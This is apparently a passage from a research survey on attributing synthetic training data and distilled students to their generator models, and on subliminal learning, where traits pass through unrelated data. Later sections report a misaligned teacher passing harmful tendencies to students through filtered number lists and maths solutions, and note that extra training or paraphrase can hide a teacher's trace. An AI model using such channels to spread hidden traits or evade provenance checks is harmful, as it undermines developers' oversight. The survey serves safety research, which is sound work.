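Comparing likelihoods has the same weakness. A text with probability e^−500 under A and e^−510 under B favours A by 10 nats, even if A's own texts of that length typically have probabilities near e^−300. If the data came from a third model, C, whose writing resembles A's slightly more than B's, the evidence for A over B grows with the size of the dataset, and the investigator becomes nearly certain that A generated it.

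Open-set attribution therefore needs a check on whether the best candidate fits well in absolute terms. Radvand and colleagues use the average of −log p per token, where p is the probability that the candidate model gives the token. If the candidate wrote the text, this average settles near its usual value for the candidate's own writing. A different value points to another source, which may not be on the list of candidates. The test can't detect a different source if its text has the same average, and it needs the candidate's token probabilities. Some providers supply these, but Anthropic does not, so an investigator would have to estimate them by sampling the model many times.

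*Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* measured how well a detector recognises that a text comes from an unknown generator, using financial-risk texts by seven models. It reported AUROC, here the probability that the detector ranks a random text from an unknown generator as less familiar than a random text from a known one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When the detector was trained on six of the models and the seventh served as the unknown generator, AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.99 depending on which model was left out. For five further models not used to build the detector, it was between 0.97 and 0.99.

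Even a method that ranks candidates well needs a suitable threshold for rejecting all of them. Ko and colleagues gave a version of ATLAS three candidates, GPT, Claude and Gemini, and had it reject a text if no adapter predicted the text better than the unadapted model. They tested it on two outside models with no reported history of distillation from those families. ATLAS rejected 68.2% of the texts from Falcon3-7B-Instruct and 74.6% of those from Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct, and wrongly attributed the remaining 31.8% and 25.4% to one of the three candidates.

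The classifier rejected at most 0.4% of the texts from seven recent models made by DeepSeek, MiniMax and the developers of GLM and Kimi. It labelled 93.8% of the texts from MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo as Claude's. An investigator who considered only these three candidates would therefore very probably name the wrong company for a dataset written by that model.

Unlisted models are hardest to recognise as unlisted when they are related to a listed model. Munir and colleagues trained a classifier on texts from four models, including the original GPT-2, and then tested it with GPT-2's texts replaced by those of a copy fine-tuned on a Reddit forum. If "GPT-2" counts as the right answer for the copy, the classifier was right on 93% of the texts from all four sources, compared with 96% before the replacement. That answer correctly identifies the copy's parent model but not the checkpoint that produced the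 texts.

Research on images has found the same pattern. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) describes a classifier trained on 17 image generators and tested on 10 others. It was worst at rejecting fine-tuned variants as unknown, and confidently assigned them to a related generator from its training set. This is a serious limitation for anyone worried about trait transfer, because a model fine-tuned to give harmful advice is related to its harmless original in the same way.

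A narrow lead for the top candidate may be a sign that neither the true model nor a close relative is on the list. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) ranked possible base models for five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using the models' internal states, which a dataset does not provide. When they removed the true base from the list, another model from the same developer ranked first in all five cases. When they also removed the closest relatives, the top candidate scored less than 1% above the runner-up in four of the five. They add that a rule for when to name no candidate would need separate data to set its threshold.

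### Estimating the shares in a mixed dataset

A dataset may have several generators, and then the question is how much each one wrote. Counting the classifier's labels gives a biased answer, but its known error rates can correct the bias. Suppose A and B are the only generators. On reference outputs, the classifier labels A's text as A 90% of the time and B's text as A 20% of the time. If A wrote a share π of the dataset, the expected share of A labels is

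0.90π + 0.20(1 − π).

If the classifier labels 55% of the documents as A, then

π = (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.50,

so A wrote half of the dataset. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Dividing by 0.70 also magnifies random error. With 1,000 independent documents, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points for the share of A labels and 2.2 points for π. If the classifier labelled A's text as A only 55% of the time and B's text as A 45% of the time, the divisor would be 0.10 and the standard error for π would be about 16 points. Estimates for sibling models are therefore much less precise than estimates for unrelated ones.

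If a third generator, C, wrote some of the dataset and the investigator doesn't know about it, the formula gives wrong shares, and the label counts alone don't reveal the error. Suppose the classifier labels 55% of C's texts as A. A dataset written entirely by C would then get 55% A labels, and the formula would give A and B half each. The result would be the same for a dataset that was a quarter A, a quarter B and half C. If the investigator knows about C and has reference outputs from it, a classifier with three labels can provide enough equations to solve for all three shares.

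The error rates must also be the same in the dataset as in the reference outputs. If someone had paraphrased the texts, the classifier might recognise only 60% of A's texts while still labelling 20% of B's as A. An even mixture would then produce 40% A labels, and the formula would give A's share as 29%.

A less ambitious goal is to decide whether a particular model wrote most of a dataset or very little of it. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) presents a test for this called Anubis. It computes the probability of each sample under the target model and sorts the samples into bands of similar probability. It then draws fresh samples from the target and compares how many fall in each band with how many of the dataset's samples do. A further test looks within the bands for samples that occur more often in one set than the other.

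Canonne and colleagues mixed three small code models' solutions to the same 164 Python problems. Anubis distinguished sets in which the target model wrote at least 90% of the programs from sets in which it wrote at most 30%, with an AUROC above 0.9. However, each set had up to 2,000 programs for a single problem, whereas a training dataset often has one answer per prompt. Anubis also needs the target's probabilities, so it cannot test for a model whose provider withholds them.

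### Sibling releases and changed system prompts

In tests by Ko and colleagues, ATLAS's attribution score fell by less than two percentage points when the subject changed and the system prompt added a persona, but by 15 points when the text came from later releases of the same model families. An investigator trying to name a family should therefore collect reference outputs from as many of its releases as possible.

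Naming the exact release is harder, but having many documents in a dataset makes up for much of the difficulty. Sun and colleagues' classifier could tell the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 apart only 63.1% of the time. If that accuracy held equally for both models, a majority vote over 101 independent documents would be right more than 99% of the time. The vote would still be of little use if the reference outputs came from different prompts than the dataset did, and this difference shifted every label the same way.

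Another problem with telling apart models fine-tuned from the same base is that a classifier may recognise the subject of the fine-tuning data. Munir and colleagues distinguished four versions of GPT-2, each fine-tuned on a different Reddit forum, with 57% accuracy, where chance was 25%. Mistakes were somewhat more common between forums with similar vocabulary. The classifier may therefore have relied partly on topic, and its accuracy might fall if all four models wrote about the same thing.

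Robustness to personas doesn't help a developer who needs to separate the owl-prompted teacher's lists from the same model's unprompted ones. With open weights, the developer could compute each list's probability with and without the owl prompt and add up the log-likelihood ratios, but this requires guessing the prompt. The number of possible system prompts is practically unlimited, so attribution at this level is nearly always an open-set problem.

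### Filtering

Developers often discard much of what a generator writes, keeping only answers that are correct, well formatted or highly rated. Suppose the filter keeps text x with probability k(x), and shares K_A and K_B of the two generators' texts pass. For a text that survives, the likelihood ratio is

[P_A(x)k(x)/K_A] / [P_B(x)k(x)/K_B] = [P_A(x)/P_B(x)] × [K_B/K_A].

The filter's result for the individual text cancels out, leaving the difference in pass rates, which can be enough to reverse the conclusion. If 50% of A's texts pass and 45% of B's do, an investigator who ignores the filter adds 0.105 nats in favour of A for every document. Across a hundred documents, this error adds up to 10.5 nats, more than the 10 nats of real evidence in the earlier example.

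If the investigator can work out which filter was used, the remedy is to put the reference outputs through it too. Ko and colleagues applied one filter to all five families, aiming for 90 to 220 words and keeping a prompt only if every family's answer passed. ATLAS still reached 99.7%, so mild filtering does not hide which family generated the data. Heavy filtering may hide it, because a filter that accepts only one form of correct answer leaves the generators little room to differ.

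### Paraphrase and human editing

Rewriting the texts makes their generator harder to identify than filtering does, because it replaces the words. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* had models rewrite the seven generators' texts in four ways, then tested a word-frequency classifier trained only on the originals on the rewritten versions. It also tested conformal prediction, which uses reference texts to set a threshold so that the list of plausible sources includes the true one about 95% of the time. The procedure names a source only if exactly one is on the list, and otherwise abstains.

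The table gives percentages of all texts. The first column of figures is for the classifier that always had to name a generator. Random guessing would score about 14% on that task.

| Version of the text | Correct when forced to name a source | Named when allowed to abstain | Named wrongly when allowed to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 94.7 | 0.4 |
| Translated and translated back | 96.7 | 72.7 | 0.4 |
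| Paraphrased by a model from another family | 53.1 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Rewritten to hide its source | 46.9 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| Rewritten in the style of company reports | 29.0 | 54.7 | 40.8 |

On the paraphrases, the procedure usually abstained and very rarely named the wrong source. On texts rewritten in the style of company reports, however, about three out of four of the names it gave were wrong. For the worst-affected generator, 85.7% of all texts received a single wrong name. If most of those names were the same, combining the evidence across the dataset would strengthen the error. The 95% guarantee does not apply here because it assumes that new texts resemble the reference texts.

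Rewriting did not remove the evidence of the original generator, though. When a classifier based on character sequences was also trained on rewritten examples, its accuracy was between 99.3% and 99.8% on all four kinds of rewriting. When it was trained on three kinds and tested on the fourth, accuracy averaged 95.7%, with a low of 83.4% on the company-report style. Sun and colleagues also found high accuracy on paraphrases after training on paraphrases. An investigator who suspects rewriting should therefore rewrite the reference outputs in several ways before training the classifier. All four methods were requests to a language model, so the results are weak evidence about a longer cleaning process.

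The experiments above used models for rewriting, and people edit differently. A human editor who corrects a few facts keeps most of the original wording. If half of each document survives and the edited half is uninformative, the evidence might fall from 0.1 to 0.05 nats per document, and the investigator would need twice as many documents. The editor's own habits could also count as evidence for the wrong candidate, especially if one person edited the whole dataset. Radvand and colleagues report that their tests still worked after many deliberate edits, but Ko and colleagues list text written jointly by people and models as a problem for future work.

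### Who is the generator of a rewritten text?

If model R paraphrases a text by model A, it is not obvious which model to name as the generator. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) compares the problem to the puzzle about a ship whose parts have all been replaced, and notes that some studies assume authorship stays the same after a paraphrase while others assume it changes. The paraphrase may also closely resemble what R would have written on the subject by itself.

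In the literal sense R is the generator, because it sampled every token of the final text. But the probability of a final text y is

P(y) = Σ P_A(x) R(y | x),

where the sum runs over every original x that A might have written, and R(y | x) is the probability that R turns x into y. Changing either model changes the distribution of the dataset, so the full answer is the pair of models in their order of use.

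When one model (A) generates a dataset and another (R) paraphrases it, which model matters more depends on the purpose of the identification. A provider that forbids training on its outputs wants to know about A. A developer who wants to know whose token probabilities the student will imitate has to start with R, although A still influences what the texts contain. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* counted only the original generator as correct, so a method that correctly recognised the paraphrasing model would have scored zero.

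## Traces of the generator in a trained student

After a developer trains a student, the dataset may stay private or disappear, so outsiders can only query the model. They may still be able to identify the teacher, because the student has learned to imitate the teacher's token probabilities. A *residual fingerprint* is the part of a generator's fingerprint that shows up in a student or remains in a dataset after editing.

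To look for traces of the generator, an investigator sends the same test prompts to the student and every candidate teacher, then works out which candidate's text the student most probably trained on. This differs from finding which weights a model descends from, as Foley and colleagues did. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the two questions have different answers because its weights came from Qwen and its training text came from R1. Both can influence how the model writes, so an investigator looking for traces of one can mistake traces of the other for them.

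### Why direct comparison fails

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, each on the outputs of one of five teachers: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral and Gemma2-9B. The students learned to summarise, answer questions with reasoning, or follow instructions.

Perplexity was not a reliable guide to which teacher had trained a student. It is the exponential of the average −log p per token, so it is low when a model gives a text high probability. A teacher ought to give low perplexity to its own student's text, but on summaries of film reviews, Gemma gave its student's text much higher perplexity.

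Comparing the wording worked no better. When a student of Llama3-8B answered science questions, its similarity in word counts was 0.54 with its real teacher and 0.56 with Llama3-70B. Classifiers that used only such similarity scores had an average AUROC of about 0.52, barely better than guessing. This is probably because all the models were answering the same questions, so much of their shared vocabulary came from the questions.

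Grammar was more informative. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech and looked for recurring sequences of four, which they call templates. For example, "the old house in" and "a new rule for" both fit the template determiner, adjective, noun, preposition. They trained a simple classifier to predict the teacher from a text's use of the 50 most common templates across all the teachers, then ran it on the students' outputs.

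The PoS Templates classifier's accuracy ranged from 0.51 on one set of science questions to 0.71 on summaries of medical papers, where chance is 0.2. It beat a classifier based on words and short phrases on six of the seven datasets. The paper's discussion gives slightly different figures from its results table, such as 0.48 instead of 0.55 for instruction following, but all are more than twice chance. Wadhwa and colleagues admit that the practical value of such accuracies is unclear. The classifier also works only for closed-set attribution.

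### Comparing the student with its earlier self

Another approach is to measure how training changed the student. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, call their method DistillDetect. It compares the student S with a reference model R, ideally the checkpoint from just before the distillation. For an answer y written by a candidate teacher, the score is

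f(y) = ℓ_R(y) − ℓ_S(y),

where ℓ is a model's average −log p per token. The score is high if the answer became much more probable between R and S. DistillDetect averages the scores over many prompts and picks the candidate with the highest average. It also counts how often each candidate comes out on top when the scores are sorted and compared rank by rank.

Subtracting the reference loss matters because some models write text that is easy for any model to predict. Suppose candidate A's answers have a loss of 0.60 under the student and 0.65 under the reference, while B's have 0.90 and 1.30. The student gives A's answers the higher probability, but so did the reference, before distillation. Distillation lowered the loss on B's answers by 0.40 and on A's by only 0.05, so B is the more likely teacher.

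Rawat and colleagues tested this on 19 students with 1.5 to 4 billion weights, each trained on maths solutions by GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen-3-8B or Llama-3.3-70B. With Gemma-3-27B as a fourth candidate, DistillDetect identified the right teacher every time. Without the reference, the students' probabilities identified the right teacher for 28.6% of the Llama-taught students and none of the others. In a further test on one small Qwen model, 32 training examples were enough to make the teacher identifiable.

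The method needs token probabilities from the student and the reference, but only text from the candidate teachers. It also works poorly without the teacher's reasoning. Models such as R1 write a long chain of reasoning before the final answer, and when Rawat and colleagues kept only R1's final answers, accuracy on seven R1 students fell from 100% to zero. Some providers hide this reasoning, which makes their models harder to identify as teachers.

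An unknown system prompt also makes the generator harder to identify. When Llama-3.3-70B had written the training data under an unusual set of formatting instructions, DistillDetect identified it for only half of the students. Showing each candidate model some of the student's answers as examples raised this to three out of four. The students had learned the style that Llama used under those instructions, which differed from the style the investigator saw when querying it without them.

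The most serious limitation is the need for a reference model R that has not trained on the teacher's text. If it has, R and the student S both give that text high probability, so most of the difference between them disappears and what remains reflects later training. Developers do not always release a checkpoint from before the distillation, and an outsider may not know which checkpoint that is.

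The choice of reference also determines what a positive result means. Rawat and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-MoE-16B, an older model from the same company, and found OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview near the top of the ranking. They present this result as preliminary. It cannot show whether DeepSeek copied OpenAI's reasoning examples, because the score reflects everything that changed between the two models, including AI text that DeepSeek collected from the web by accident.

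### How SCOUT works

SCOUT, the method of Jang and colleagues, needs only text from the student and the candidate generators. Like PoS Templates, it uses parts of speech, but it builds one profile from all of a candidate's answers, whereas PoS Templates learns from individual answers.

The software tags the first 2,000 characters of each answer y and counts every run of three, four or five consecutive tags. Call the resulting list of counts φ(y). The profile of candidate T is its average over the N test prompts x₁ to x_N:

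Φ(T) = (1/N) Σ φ(T(xᵢ)).

Punctuation and layout symbols have tags too, so a profile includes more than grammar. Llama-3.3-70B's most distinctive patterns come from headings such as "## Step 1:", and Qwen-3-8B's from phrases with "let me". GPT-OSS-120B often leaves out subjects and articles, as in "Need third".

SCOUT then removes patterns that all the candidates use at similar rates. It converts each profile to shares that add up to one, and for each pattern it computes

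c = (standard deviation of the pattern's share across candidates) / (mean share).

The 15% of patterns with the lowest c drop out of both the answers and the profiles. On each prompt, the distance between model M's answer and T's profile is

δᵢ(M, T) = 1 − cos(φ(M(xᵢ)), Φ(T)),

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists contain the patterns in the same proportions.

These distances are not yet comparable, because one candidate may write so generically that every model is close to it. SCOUT corrects for this by measuring how far the other candidates are from T. Let μᵢ(T) be their average distance from T on prompt i, and σ(T) the standard deviation of their distances over all prompts. The calibrated score is

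Z(S, T) = (1/N) Σ [δᵢ(S, T) − μᵢ(T)] / σ(T).

Suppose the student's average distance is 0.30 from A and 0.32 from B, while the other candidates average 0.29 from A and 0.42 from B. If σ is 0.05 in both cases, the scores are 0.2 for A and −2.0 for B. The student is slightly closer to A than to B, but the other candidates are also close to A, so only the student's closeness to B is unusual. SCOUT therefore chooses B, which has the lower score.

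To decide whether to abstain, it computes the gap between the two lowest scores,

G = Z(S, runner-up) − Z(S, best),

and names the best candidate only if G is at least a threshold τ. In the example, G is 2.2 if there is no closer runner-up. The threshold comes from students whose teachers are known, excluding the group under test.

### R1's trace after further training

Jang and colleagues tested whether a teacher's trace survives later training, using twelve models descended from the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. Ten had been trained further with rewards or self-play but no new text from R1. The other two had been trained on more of R1's text.

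The test used ten candidates and 200 prompts from each of four collections. OMI and s1 contain mainly maths and reasoning problems, while OASST1 and Dolly contain general requests. Each method had to choose a candidate. The table shows how many of the twelve models each method assigned to R1.

| Method | OMI | s1 | OASST1 | Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| PoS Templates | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
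| DistillDetect, reference from before the distillation | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| DistillDetect, already distilled parent as reference | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

SCOUT also assigned both distilled parents to R1 on all four collections, but neither of the original Qwen models. The last row shows the problem with a late reference, since the parent had already learned from R1. Even with the right reference, DistillDetect failed on most of the general requests.

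The perfect scores are less conclusive than they look because all twelve models have the same teacher and descend from two parents, so they are not independent tests. The results on general requests also depend on how many patterns SCOUT filters out. On OASST1, it assigned all twelve models to R1 when it removed 15% of patterns, but only one when it removed none and only one when it removed 25%. The maths results were the same at every setting.

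Better evidence that the trace lasts comes from 13 other public series of checkpoints, with five different teachers. Jang and colleagues measured how much closer each checkpoint was to its known teacher than, on average, to the other candidates. On both maths collections, this margin rose after distillation and stayed above its original level at every later checkpoint. But it did not usually grow, and among the twelve R1 descendants it exceeded the parent's margin in only 10 of 24 comparisons.

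### Missing teachers and close relatives

The R1 test always included the true teacher. In separate experiments, Jang and colleagues trained 19 students on maths and 19 on general requests, then tested each with its teacher among the four candidates and again with the teacher removed. A method counted as naming a teacher only if it chose the same candidate on two prompt collections and passed its threshold on both. The table gives the number of students out of 19.

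| Method | Maths: right teacher named | Maths: wrong name after removal | General: right teacher named | General: wrong name after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 18 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| PoS Templates | 14 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| DistillDetect | 11 | 3 | 13 | 5 |

DistillDetect did somewhat better in the original maths experiments by Rawat and colleagues, naming the correct teacher 13 times and never a wrong one. In both papers it made more errors when the threshold came only from students of other teachers. With that threshold, Jang and colleagues counted 10 wrong names from DistillDetect in maths and 12 on general requests. SCOUT still gave no wrong names, but in maths its decisions on whether to accept or abstain were correct in 58 of 76 cases, down from 74. This harder version is more realistic because an investigator usually has no students of the same teacher to calibrate on.

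Removing the teacher left three candidates mostly unrelated to it. SCOUT was much less accurate when the candidates included close relatives. Jang and colleagues tested seven models trained on R1's text, each time adding the other six to the original ten candidates. SCOUT had chosen R1 for all seven models with the original ten candidates, but it chose R1 for only one with all sixteen. Every other text-only method did equally badly. DistillDetect, which used a reference from before the distillation, still chose R1 for six.

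The calibration cannot solve this problem because each candidate's correction is the same for every student. It can correct for a candidate that is close to all models, but not for one that is close to this student because both started from Qwen weights and trained on similar text. The reference checkpoint helps because it contains much of what the student inherited from its base model. Without one, "R1 or a model trained on R1's text" may be the most specific answer the evidence supports.

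### Students with several teachers

A second teacher can quickly replace the trace of the first. Jang and colleagues further trained students of one teacher on 800 responses from another, in 36 combinations. SCOUT identified the second teacher in 16 cases after 40 responses, in 33 after 120, and in all 36 from 200 onwards. Its answer never changed for the 18 students that continued with their original teacher.

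SCOUT was also tested on a separate set of 18 students with the second teacher removed from the list of candidates, to see whether it could recover the first. It identified the first teacher in all 18 students after they had trained on 20 responses from the second, but in only six after the full 1,000, which is what guessing among three candidates would give. A developer could therefore hide distillation by adding a round of training on permitted text, and an abstention by SCOUT is weak evidence that a candidate supplied no data.

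When a student learns from several generators at once, the investigator may want to know how much each contributed. In principle, the student's answers could reveal this. If generator A wrote a share w of the answers to a prompt and B wrote the rest, a student that learned the mixture perfectly would give answer y with probability

P_S(y) = w P_A(y) + (1 − w) P_B(y).

Each answer would then follow either A's distribution or B's, and its opening words would make one continuation more likely than the other. The investigator could classify the answers and correct the counts for known classification errors, as with a mixed dataset. A real student might instead blend the two styles within an answer. If A had written the maths data and B the medical data, the estimated shares would also depend on which questions the investigator asked.

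The closest test of a student with more than one teacher used Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several passes. Its instruction data included answers from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jang and colleagues found that Dream-7B's margins towards both models rose after this training and stayed above their original levels in four later versions. This shows that two traces can coexist, but the researchers already knew which teachers to look for. A positive margin doesn't measure a teacher's share of the data, and a model that merely resembles one of the teachers could also get a positive margin.

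Rawat and colleagues also ran DistillDetect on X-Coder, a coding model trained on text from several reasoning models. But they left X-Coder out of their average accuracy and say their evaluation does not address students with several teachers.

Tracing individual sentences looks like a more direct way to separate the teacher's contribution from the original student's. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) takes an answer written by a distilled student and computes each sentence's probability under the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. A sentence's probability is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so long sentences are not at a disadvantage.

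If the teacher, the original student and the distilled student give a sentence nearly equal probabilities, the sentence is "shared". Otherwise the method compares the teacher with the original student. With a threshold of 0.1, a sentence with probability 0.7 under the teacher and 0.4 under the original student would be a "teacher sentence", and the reverse would be a "student sentence". If the teacher's and original student's probabilities are close but the distilled student's is different, usually higher, the sentence is "boosted", meaning distillation strengthened an existing habit. In the models Liu and colleagues tested, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average.

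This method divides sentences between one teacher and the original student, not among several teachers. The model LIMO-v2 had learned from several teachers, so Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis on all of its answers with different teachers. The same sentence can count as a teacher sentence in more than one run, so the results do not show what share of the sentences came from each teacher. Boosted sentences are even harder to divide, because the original student was already about as likely as the teacher to write them.

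Some of these experiments therefore train students on pooled text from several generators, but none mixes the text in known proportions and checks whether a method can recover them. For paraphrased text, Rawat and colleagues say it is unclear whether their method would identify the original generator, the paraphrasing model, both or neither.

### Watermarks that survive training

A provider that watermarked its text knows which pattern to look for in a student, whereas an investigator relying on natural traces can only judge whether one candidate fits better than the rest. One common watermark uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and makes green tokens slightly more likely. A student that learns from the text may also come to favour green tokens, an effect Sander and colleagues called "radioactivity" in *Watermarking Makes Language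 Models Radioactive* (2024).

Even a very small inherited preference can be detectable. Suppose half of all tokens would be green by chance, but 51% of the student's tokens are green. In 10,000 independent tokens, that is 5,100 green tokens instead of 5,000, a difference of two standard deviations. In 100,000 tokens, the difference is more than six standard deviations, which would almost never happen by chance. The test requires only the key, not a list of candidate teachers.

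According to Rawat and colleagues, later work showed that further training can often weaken or remove such watermarks. More recent designs mark the structure of sentences instead of the choice of words, to help the watermark last. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents one called PROSE. The owner chooses a subject, such as medical diagnosis, and fine-tunes a model so that its answers on that subject tend to end with a sentence that has one of several secret structures. The paper calls this a fingerprint, but it is closer to a watermark because it is deliberate.

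The owner asks a suspect model 100 new questions on the chosen subject and counts the answers that have a secret structure. The threshold is 22, which should keep false accusations below one in a thousand if the assumed error rate for a single answer is right. PROSE detected the mark in all 57 combinations of model and condition tested. A student trained on the marked model's outputs passed the threshold even when only 5% of its training data concerned the chosen subject. The 5% refers to the mix of subjects, so we can't infer from it whether a student would still pass if most of its data came from other generators.

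A watermark has to be added before anyone collects the text, and normally only the holder of the secret can test for it. Investigators can look for natural traces of any generator they can query, even if its provider took no precautions. Some of these traces are nearly as specific as a watermark. OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusual Unicode characters more often than other models do, and Rawat and colleagues found a measurable preference for them in all four students they trained on o1's text. Three Gemma models with no suspected link to o1 showed the same preference, but more weakly than any of the four students. Rawat and colleagues treat this preference as a clue that needs other evidence, because they tested it with only 100 prompts from one collection.

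### Does a matching style imply matching traits?

The studies above do not directly test whether a student that writes like its teacher has also picked up the teacher's other traits. They measured students' style and skills, but not traits such as a favourite animal or a readiness to give harmful advice. Their results on skills suggest caution about inferring such traits from style.

Rawat and colleagues found that training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on text from GPT-OSS-120B brought no major improvement in its maths. The student still acquired a clear trace of its teacher, and DistillDetect identified GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher with 100% accuracy when it had a suitable reference. Such traces can also accompany skill. Liu and colleagues found that teacher sentences were generally more common in correct answers than in incorrect ones, although this correlation could partly reflect which questions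 were easier.

Tracing a student to its teacher does not show whether the student acquired the teacher's trait. In the owl experiment, tracing the students of the prompted and unprompted teachers to the right checkpoint would not reveal which of them had acquired the preference for owls. SCOUT also found the trace across model families, for example in Gemma students of Llama and Qwen teachers. If a trait transferred only between models that share a base model, these students would have their teacher's style without the trait.

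The absence of a trace is no more reliable a sign that a trait is absent. After a second round of training, SCOUT could no longer detect the first teacher, but skills learned from that teacher may have survived. Jang and colleagues could not tell, because they had no comparison group that had learned only from the second teacher. A direct test would measure both the trace and a trait in the same students throughout training, and compare them with students of an otherwise identical teacher without the trait. If both groups showed equally strong traces but only one acquired the trait, the strength of the trace would not indicate whether the trait had transferred.

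## How traits pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues made this comparison for traits. They trained students on the outputs of two teachers with identical weights, only one of which had the trait, and the data never mentioned the trait. The work first appeared in 2025, and *Nature* published it in 2026.

### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues gave a model, the teacher, a trait by fine-tuning it or, in the main experiment, by using a system prompt about a favourite animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open models with a prompt that begins "You love cats. You think about cats all the time" and tells the model to put this love into its answers. The teacher then received requests unrelated to animals, such as to continue the list 378, 232, 489, 550 with more random three-digit numbers. A filter removed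 every answer that was badly formatted or contained anything except numbers and separators.

The student started as a fresh copy of the same base model. It trained on the remaining requests and answers, without the animal prompt, and then answered many wordings of questions such as "What's your favorite animal?" Nief and colleagues used 10,000 lists per teacher and collected 100 answers to each of 50 questions.

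The two baselines were the untrained base model and a student trained on numbers that the base model wrote without a system prompt. The second is more informative because training on any list of numbers might change what a model says about animals. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the press release for the journal version, students of GPT-4.1 teachers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite.

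The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. In a more worrying version, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful or unethical answers. Scientific American reports that students trained on its number lists became misaligned too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Other students trained on a misaligned teacher's step-by-step solutions to maths problems. Cloud and colleagues kept only solutions with correct answers and harmless reasoning, but these students still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. This experiment is closer to ordinary practice than the number lists, since developers do distil reasoning like this.

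### What one gradient step guarantees

Cloud and colleagues also proved that when a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, one sufficiently small gradient step towards imitating the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the input.

A simplified version shows why. Let d be the small change in weights that turned the shared starting point into the teacher. For an input x, let J be the matrix that gives the effect of small weight changes on the model's outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student minimises half the squared difference, with learning rate η, its step is

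Δ = η JᵀJd,

and the overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

d · Δ = η‖Jd‖²,

which is never negative. Suppose the teacher's change was itself a small step down some loss, such as one that rewards naming owls. The student's step then lowers that loss too, or at least doesn't raise it, to a first approximation. Nothing in the calculation requires x to have any connection with owls.

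The theorem leaves much about real training unproved. It gives the direction of the student's change but not its size, so it cannot predict a rise from 12% to 60%. It assumes that the student imitates the teacher's outputs, whereas a real student is trained on filtered samples of tokens. It also covers only teachers whose weights have changed. A teacher with an owl prompt has the same weights as the student at the start, so d is zero and the theorem doesn't apply unless some small change in weights would have much the same effect as the prompt.

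Real training also takes many steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, point out that the theorem evaluates the gradients at the shared starting weights and does not guarantee that they stay aligned afterwards. They tested this on a small network from the original study, which has ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student started from the same initial weights and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs using only random noise as input. Over 100 runs, it classified digits with an average accuracy of 55.28%, compared with about 10% by chance.

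At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that improved imitation with the direction that improved digit classification. The cosine between the two was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075, so they were almost perpendicular. When the researchers removed the overlapping part from every update, classification accuracy fell to 10.14%, while the student imitated the teacher as well as before. So a small overlap on most steps was enough to transfer the skill. This result supports extending the theorem to many steps in a small network, though a language model might behave differently.

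Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, found two further limits in small networks. As the teacher moved further from the shared starting weights, the student first did better, then worse, because an approximation that holds near the starting point breaks down further away. In another test, the teacher learned to swap the labels for trousers and sandals in pictures of clothing, and the student trained only on the teacher's outputs for pictures of digits. In a narrow conventional network, the student swapped the labels 41% as often as the teacher, but in two small image-recognition networks the rate was close to zero. Even with shared starting weights, the swap transferred only if the teacher's change also affected the outputs that the student saw.

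### Tokens that might carry the signal

The theorem doesn't identify which features of a number list carry the preference for owls. Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, suggest that some numbers have accidental links to some animals. A model computes the scores of tens of thousands of tokens from only a few thousand internal values, so it can't adjust every score independently. Raising the score of "owl" also slightly raises the scores of unrelated tokens, such as "087", which they call entangled tokens. On their account, the owl prompt makes "087" more frequent in the teacher's lists, the student learns to write "087" more often, and this makes "owl" more likely in its answers.

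They tested the link by prompting Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct directly. Telling the model that it loved the number 23 raised its preference for cats from 1% to 90%. This kind of prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with seven for subliminal learning. Most of the original number datasets also contained the favourite animal's entangled numbers more often than the datasets for other animals did.

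But entanglement cannot be the whole explanation. Zur and colleagues stopped GPT-4.1 nano from using any token with a probability below 5% when it wrote its lists, which removes most of the rare entangled numbers. The success rate for owls fell from 60% but was still about 28%. Madl (2026) found in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* that entanglement is a cause of number-list transfer but not the main one.

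Measuring entanglement is also difficult because some models represent a number such as 087 as one token and others as several. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) reports that, in two Qwen models, analyzing numbers of different lengths together reversed the apparent relationship between numbers and animals. The reversal disappeared when the comparison covered only numbers of the same length.

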